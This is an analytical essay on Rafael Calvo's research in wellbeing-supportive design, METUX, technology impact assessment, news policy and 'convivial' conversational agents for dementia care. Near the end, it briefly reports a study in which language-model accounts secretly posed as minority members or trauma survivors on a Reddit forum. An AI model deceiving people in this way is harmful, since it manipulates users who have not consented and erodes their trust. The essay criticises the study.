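Experts who define wellbeing may also override what users want. Nakao (2024), in *What Should Be Considered to Support well-being with AI*, describes a running app that sends reminders to people who haven't run for a while and awards badges for distance, speed and frequency. Nakao ran too hard with an app like this, injured a leg and needed rehabilitation, even though more exercise had seemed an obviously healthy goal. Nakao argues that developers can't predict how an app and its user will influence each other over months or years, so users should be able to change what the app encourages after its release.

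Self-determination theory is compatible with this proposal because autonomy is one of the three needs it identifies. A designer who overrides users for their own good frustrates a need that the design should support. The theory also does not prescribe one way of life. For example, Calvo and colleagues noted that people can autonomously put their group before themselves. Calvo and Peters had recognized the danger of paternalism in 2013, when they suggested that software could give people information to reflect on instead of nudging them.

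But the list of needs was itself defined by experts. Suppose a man understands exactly how autoplay works and still prefers an evening of videos to seeing his friends. According to the theory, he will suffer from the lack of relatedness, whatever he says, yet respect for his autonomy suggests leaving autoplay on. Calvo and colleagues wanted designers to support all three needs, but they gave no rule for when the needs conflict.

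### Tests and criticism of METUX

Designers have found METUX more useful for analysing a product than for deciding what to build. In *A review of Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (2020), Villalobos-Zúñiga recommended the paper to beginners but complained that its examples only sorted the parts of existing products into spheres. She also wanted more help interpreting the scores. Peters accepted part of this criticism in *Wellbeing supportive design* (2021), writing that METUX "does not go so far as to identify specific design guidelines" and supplying fifteen of her own.

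The model's developers were involved in the most thorough test of the questionnaires. In *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction across different spheres* (2023), Burnell, Peters and colleagues, including Ryan and Calvo, revised the four TENS scales and tested them on 1,521 people in two studies. The new versions score satisfaction and frustration separately, which the 2018 versions did not, because the two have different effects. For example, an app may do nothing for someone's friendships without damaging them.

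In the first study, 353 people answered questions about Facebook or an online learning platform. The researchers checked whether the items in each subscale measured the same thing, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × (1 − Σvᵢ / V)

Here k is the number of items, vᵢ is the variance of the answers to each item and V is the variance of the total score. Alpha approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. It was above 0.75 for every subscale except autonomy frustration in the behaviour sphere (0.66) and in the task sphere (0.69). This is a weakness in a model so concerned with autonomy, although the researchers considered both values acceptable.

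Across Facebook, TikTok, Blackboard and Moodle, people whose needs were better met in a sphere also tended to rate the technology as more usable and satisfying. Burnell and colleagues took the pattern of correlations as support for separate spheres. I find this only moderately convincing, because the same people supplied both sets of ratings, and someone who simply likes TikTok may have rated it highly on both. The industry also already measures user satisfaction, and Calvo and Peters had started from the idea that such measures are poor substitutes for wellbeing.

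The revised interface scale leaves out relatedness, because the researchers reasoned that buttons and menus don't connect people to each other. *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* presents a rival twelve-item questionnaire that includes relatedness to the technology itself as well as to other people. The difference matters more now that many people talk to conversational agents, which Calvo later studied at Imperial.

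Other researchers have mostly applied the model without testing it. Moller, Kornfield and Lu (2024) used it to organise what psychologists know about competition in digital games, and *Relationship-Centered Care* (2026) builds on the six spheres in a proposal for AI in mental health care. Neither tested whether designers who use METUX make better products. Tyack and Mekler (2024) found a similar problem with the use of the underlying theory in games research. Their *Self-determination theory and HCI games research* examined 259 works, many of which used the theory only superficially.

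Some of the most useful recent evidence concerns self-determination theory rather than METUX itself. In *Applying self-determination theory to behavior change technologies*, Gerstenberg, Høeg and colleagues (2025) looked back on two of their own health projects, one of them for people with knee osteoarthritis. The theory had helped them focus their analysis and choose questionnaires, but they had struggled to turn it into design guidelines, much as Peters had found with METUX. They also cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which health programmes based on the theory changed people's motivation more than their behaviour. Even the modest effects on behaviour may be overestimates, because small studies are more likely to be published if their results are positive.

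## Imperial College London and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

While he was a professor at Sydney, Calvo spent a sabbatical at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, according to his CogX biography. The centre opened in October 2016, so the sabbatical came after his visiting professorship of around 2013. He took up his chair at Imperial in July 2019. The CogX biography and his University of Sydney profile both list him as a professor at Imperial and Sydney at the same time, so he probably kept a title at Sydney for a while after the move.

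In a July 2020 interview with Imperial's Tech Foresight group, Calvo said he had come to Imperial "to advance our understanding of how to develop systems that follow ethical principles". He thought this was harder than it sounds. Engineers still had to learn, for example, how to build algorithms without racial or gender bias and medical decision systems that are fair to every patient.

### Design engineering and his posts at Imperial

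The Dyson School of Design Engineering opened in 2014 with a donation from the James Dyson Foundation. Design engineers combine traditional engineering with design to work on problems ranging from the comfort of airline passengers to prostheses for athletes, according to Imperial College London's *An introduction to Design Engineering*.

Robert Shorten, the head of the school, gives a more ambitious definition in Imperial College London's *About Us*. He argues that engineers have traditionally made better products without considering how those products change what people do. A more efficient car, for example, does less for the climate if lower fuel costs lead its owner to drive further. Shorten wants engineers to design technologies and behaviours together, which is close to what Calvo and Peters had been arguing since 2013.

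Calvo was Director for Research at the school by July 2020. He still had the title in November 2022, according to Atlas University's *Imperial College London* (2022), a notice of a meeting with him. By April 2025, Imperial College London listed Billy Wu as Director of Research. In June 2026, the college's staff list, *Research Academics*, gave Calvo's title only as Chair in Engineering Design. Lee, Fonseca and Akhtar (2026), in *Designing Mobile and Wearable Sensor-Fused Conversational Agents for Health and Wellbeing*, add that he is the school's Director of Community Engagement and Outreach.

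He was also co-editor of *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* in 2020 and still in February 2024.

### The centre and its Imperial spoke

The Leverhulme Centre studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. Price, then its academic director, wrote in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that it started with a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust and had partners at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley. It now has a hub in Cambridge and "spokes", or groups at other universities, at Imperial and Berkeley. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the centre's subjects include the transparency of algorithms, automated warfare, consciousness and the effects of AI on democracy.

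The other co-leader of the Imperial spoke is Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial and a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind. The Leverhulme Centre's *Film and video by Murray Shanahan* listed him as co-leader in July 2024, and in November 2025 the centre's staff page still had places for two co-leaders at Imperial. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (Calvo and Peters, 2025) lists Calvo as co-lead in October 2025. Calvo's August 2026 biography omits the role, although his laboratory still belonged to the spoke that month. He therefore held the post until at least late 2025 and may well still hold it.

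Some biographies, including the introduction to the 2020 interview, mistakenly call him co-lead of the whole centre. Stephen Cave is its academic director and Rachel Adams its executive director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Dorian Peters also works there, as an assistant professor in ethical design.

### Trust, values and attention

In the interview, Calvo objected to the common assumption that trust is a technical problem that engineers can solve by making a system more secure or accurate. People also have to accept what the system does with their data and how far it tries to change their behaviour. A fitness app could work perfectly and still lose its users' trust if the company sold their records to insurers.

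He also rejected the belief that technology is value neutral and that engineers therefore only have to worry about accuracy. If a company's managers favoured men in past hiring, a program that learns to predict their decisions accurately will also favour men. The engineer made a value judgement by choosing those decisions as the standard.

Calvo repeated his criticism of platforms such as YouTube and Facebook that profit from users' attention. In his view, they treat people as a means to an end and as a source of time to extract, much as other industries have treated the natural environment. He thought more companies were starting to see the problem but gave no examples.

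### An impact assessment for technology

*Advancing impact assessment for intelligent systems*, which Calvo, Peters and Cave published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2020, took environmental impact assessment as a partial model. Before a company builds a mine, assessors estimate what the mine will take from the environment and what waste it will leave, and weigh these against the benefits. For a company that runs on personal data, human activity is both the raw material and the product, and unhappiness or social harm is the waste.

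They proposed a "human impact assessment for technology", which would differ from an environmental impact assessment. A mine changes little once it is open, but developers update software constantly and some systems keep learning from new data. Software also crosses borders easily. Its effects are therefore hard to predict, and assessors would have to keep measuring them after release. Software developers, unlike civil engineers, also have no training in impact assessment.

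Two narrower kinds of assessment already existed. EU law requires one for data protection, and some governments assess automated decision systems before buying them. Calvo and colleagues wanted developers to start assessing much earlier, during design, and to cover every use of intelligent technology. They recommended that a first version take its structure from an existing set of principles, such as the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and measure effects with social science methods. It would include the existing assessments where they apply, require compliance with technical standards and gather the views of everyone affected.

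For a video platform, this might mean measuring viewers' autonomy and wellbeing before and after the company introduces autoplay, asking their families as well, and repeating the process after each major update. In *As humanity's relationship with AI grows, experts call for protective framework*, Brogan gives other questions that such guidance could cover, including whether an AI assistant that phones a restaurant in a realistic human voice has to tell the person who answers that it is a machine.

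Calvo and colleagues responded to the usual objection that regulation slows innovation by arguing that drug companies innovate under strict rules, and that few people would trust their products without them. Measurement is a harder problem, because the proposed assessment depends heavily on what people report about their own experience, whereas a chemist can measure a pollutant in a river. The METUX questionnaires have the same weakness, so a manipulative product might pass. The article also doesn't settle who would check the assessments or what would happen to a product that did badly.

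Some of the technical standards were to come from the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which was preparing specifications on privacy, security and psychological wellbeing. Calvo's University of Sydney profile lists him as a member of the initiative but doesn't describe his role.

### From principles to a design process

By 2020, governments, companies and professional bodies had published more than 70 sets of ethical principles for AI. *Responsible AI* (Peters, Vold and colleagues, 2020), with Calvo as last author, used a summary that reduces them to five: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, justice and "explicability". The first four are also the standard principles of medical ethics, while explicability applies only to AI.

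An engineer can agree with all five and still not know what to build. Fairness, for example, may require extra support for a disadvantaged group in one setting and identical treatment in another. Peters and colleagues thought that no principle could be specific enough to settle such cases and broad enough to apply everywhere. They therefore proposed a process for making the decisions, based on the "double diamond", a popular diagram of the stages of design from the UK Design Council:

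| Phase | Usual work | Addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Study the needs and lives of the people affected | Ask them about wellbeing and ethical concerns too |
| Insights | Analyse what the research found | Look for likely harms, biases and conflicts between values |
| Ideation | Think of possible designs | Bring psychological needs and ethical conflicts into the discussion |
| Prototypes | Build and test some of them | Consider the good and bad effects of each with users and others |
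| Evaluation in use | None in the original diagram | Measure the effects on users and other people after launch |

The article's second framework is the six spheres from METUX, which the team can use to look for effects beyond the screen. Peters and colleagues applied both frameworks to online therapy. They expected engineers to work with philosophers and psychologists, but not to do their jobs for them.

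The team also records its decisions and reasons so that the public can later see why it chose, for example, more accuracy over more privacy. Peters and colleagues acknowledged that the process can't guarantee a harmless product. It also can't guarantee good faith, because a company could complete every phase, record its reasons and still put its revenue first.

### Evidence to the House of Lords

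Calvo, in *written evidence (FON0047)*, to the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, applied his ideas about autonomy to journalism. The committee was holding an inquiry into the future of news, and his evidence has the date 12 February 2024. He made five recommendations to the government:

1. Support research across disciplines that helps news organisations produce advertising and editorial messages that support people's autonomy and don't try to control them.
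2. Regulate "dark patterns", which are designs that exploit people's emotions, personal characteristics or cognitive biases. He wanted an eventual ban.
3. Find ways to regulate business models that depend on manipulation, and distinguish them from other ways to pay for news, such as subscriptions. News channels should also have to explain their business models to the public.
4. Require companies to disclose their use of generative AI and name the platform.
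5. Support research on how companies can influence people in ways that support their autonomy.

His argument starts from evidence that people feel less autonomous when they think someone is watching or manipulating them. Advertising systems track people to influence them, and much of the news industry depends on advertising. Calvo proposed that people's sense of autonomy is the main factor in whether they trust the news. If he is right, people can trust a biased newspaper as long as it is open about its bias. He preferred subscriptions to advertising, but because some people can't afford to subscribe, he wanted the government to ensure a reliable free source such as the BBC.

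He also expected generative AI to concentrate influence. News organisations would use it to cut costs, and the choice of AI platform might become an editor's most important decision.

The link between autonomy and trust in news is still a hypothesis. The research Calvo cited concerns motivation, wellbeing and people's experience of digital products, not trust in news. Researchers could test the idea with existing questionnaires for autonomy. But even a strong correlation would leave a problem for policy, because a reader who shares a newspaper's prejudices may not feel manipulated and may trust false stories.

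### The Wellbeing Technologies Lab

Calvo directs the Wellbeing Technologies Lab at the Dyson School. In August 2026 it had four projects:

- Conversational Care explores and tests safe uses of conversational AI for people with dementia, their carers and health workers. The UK Dementia Research Institute funds it, and health professionals there work on it with the lab.
- CALMS, or Culturally Appropriate Language Model Systems, is about language models that suit the culture of the people who use them.
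- IMPACT Peru develops digital health tools for dementia in Peru, where community health workers screen older people in their homes.
- Community-led AI Health Futures asks people from diverse communities to imagine healthcare with AI.

The lab's page lists no results for any of them. An earlier conversational agent, for people with asthma, got as far as a feasibility study in 2024, with Calvo as the last author. Such studies mainly establish whether a larger trial is practical, and only that trial can show whether patients' health improves.

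### Convivial conversational agents

In the October 2025 paper, Calvo and Peters began their reasoning for the dementia work with a shortage of carers. Nearly a million people in the UK have dementia, and one form of support needs about one case officer for every 40 patients. The country would need about 25,000 case officers, in addition to doctors and nurses. Calvo and Peters doubted that the health service could pay for that many, or even find them. Conversational agents could do some of the work, such as regular check-ups, help with equipment in the home and a first response to urgent needs.

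They worry about how this would affect relationships between people. Suppose a nurse visits a man with dementia every week. They get to know each other, and his daughter tells the nurse how she is coping. The health service then hands the check-ups to an agent, which talks to the man every day. The number of "care contacts", a common measure of community healthcare in the UK, goes up. But the nurse comes less often, and the daughter phones less because she assumes that the agent is looking after him. The man may end up more alone even if each conversation with the agent goes well.

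A study that only asks users about the agent would miss this harm. To describe what designers should protect, Calvo and Peters drew on Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society. Illich argued in 1973 that machines serve people only within limits, beyond which people begin to serve the machines. He called a society that keeps its tools within those limits "convivial". Calvo and Peters adopted his concern for people's ability to live together tolerantly, their autonomy, and their relationships. Autonomy and relatedness are also two of the three needs in self-determination theory, so researchers can measure them with its questionnaires.

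A convivial agent does more than share its users' values. For example, it would not help a family keep an elderly relative away from her friends, even though an agent that simply adopted the family's values would.

Illich also feared that tools could grow out of control and become people's masters, which resembles some warnings about advanced AI. Calvo and Peters briefly mention "dystopian superintelligence narratives", but they consider "very real and growing power disparities" more important. This is the closest Calvo comes to discussing catastrophic AI risk in the interview, the articles and the parliamentary evidence. He takes no position on how likely a catastrophe is, and his post at a centre that studies long-term risks doesn't imply one.

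Calvo and Peters made four recommendations:

1. Study individuals and groups together. The existing questionnaires cover only individuals, so researchers also need methods from sociology, anthropology and Indigenous research.
2. Find out how automation affects relationships, for example by interviewing carers and patients in pairs and observing care in the home.
3. Include patients, families and carers throughout the design, even though they have little time and medical trials usually fix their methods in advance.
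4. Ask how automation can help human carers reach more people, and accept that the answer may be to use no technology.

They support the fourth with the example of community health workers in India, Brazil and Peru. These countries extended public health care by creating jobs that require less training than nursing, and technology helps the workers without replacing them.

Calvo and Peters accepted that keeping AI out of human relationships will sometimes be the best way to protect them, but they argued that the shortage of care makes it a moral imperative to study how to use AI well. The shortage justifies research, but it doesn't show that agents can provide the missing care, and the most successful example in the paper relied on hiring more people. Community health workers need less training, so they may also be a partial answer to the problem of the 25,000 case officers.

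The paper is less convincing on conflicts between autonomy and family harmony. One of its examples is an agent that discusses reproductive rights with an adolescent. Calvo and Peters want the agent to consider her family's circumstances and values, because her decision will affect them too. But she may be asking an agent because she disagrees with her family, and the paper has no rule for that case.

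Its evidence consists of examples. In one project, Calvo and other researchers worked with patients, carers and experts to design mindfulness exercises for Amazon's Alexa, which people with early dementia do together with their carers. Another example comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people discuss contentious topics respectfully. Researchers secretly added accounts run by a language model, some of which posed as members of minority groups or survivors of trauma. Calvo and Peters wrote that a convivial approach would surely have prevented this. The ordinary rule that researchers need people's consent would have prevented it too, so the case doesn't establish that conviviality adds anything. They report no trial comparing a convivial agent with an ordinary one, and their prediction that convivial design will make agents more effective remains untested.

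### Agents that use wearable data

Calvo's work in 2026 also covers agents that draw on data from smartwatches and similar devices. Lee, Fonseca and Akhtar, who all have posts at Imperial, planned a three-hour tutorial on these agents for a conference in Swansea that opened on 31 August. They invited Calvo to give a fifteen-minute talk on positive computing.

Lee and colleagues argue that health apps show people charts and leave them to work out what the numbers mean, while a general chatbot gives fluent advice without data on how its user has slept. An agent with access to the data could do better, but its wording matters. To support autonomy, it might ask whether the user would like to look at a few easy options for the day instead of ordering, "You must walk now." It also has to avoid overinterpreting the data, since a low step count is not direct evidence of depression.

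The organisers had participants write instructions for agents with different personalities, such as a motivating coach or an objective analyst, and compare how each would discuss the same simulated readings. The exercise could teach people to write more considerate agents, but it couldn't test whether those agents improve anyone's health because the organisers left out clinical validation and long-term studies of users.
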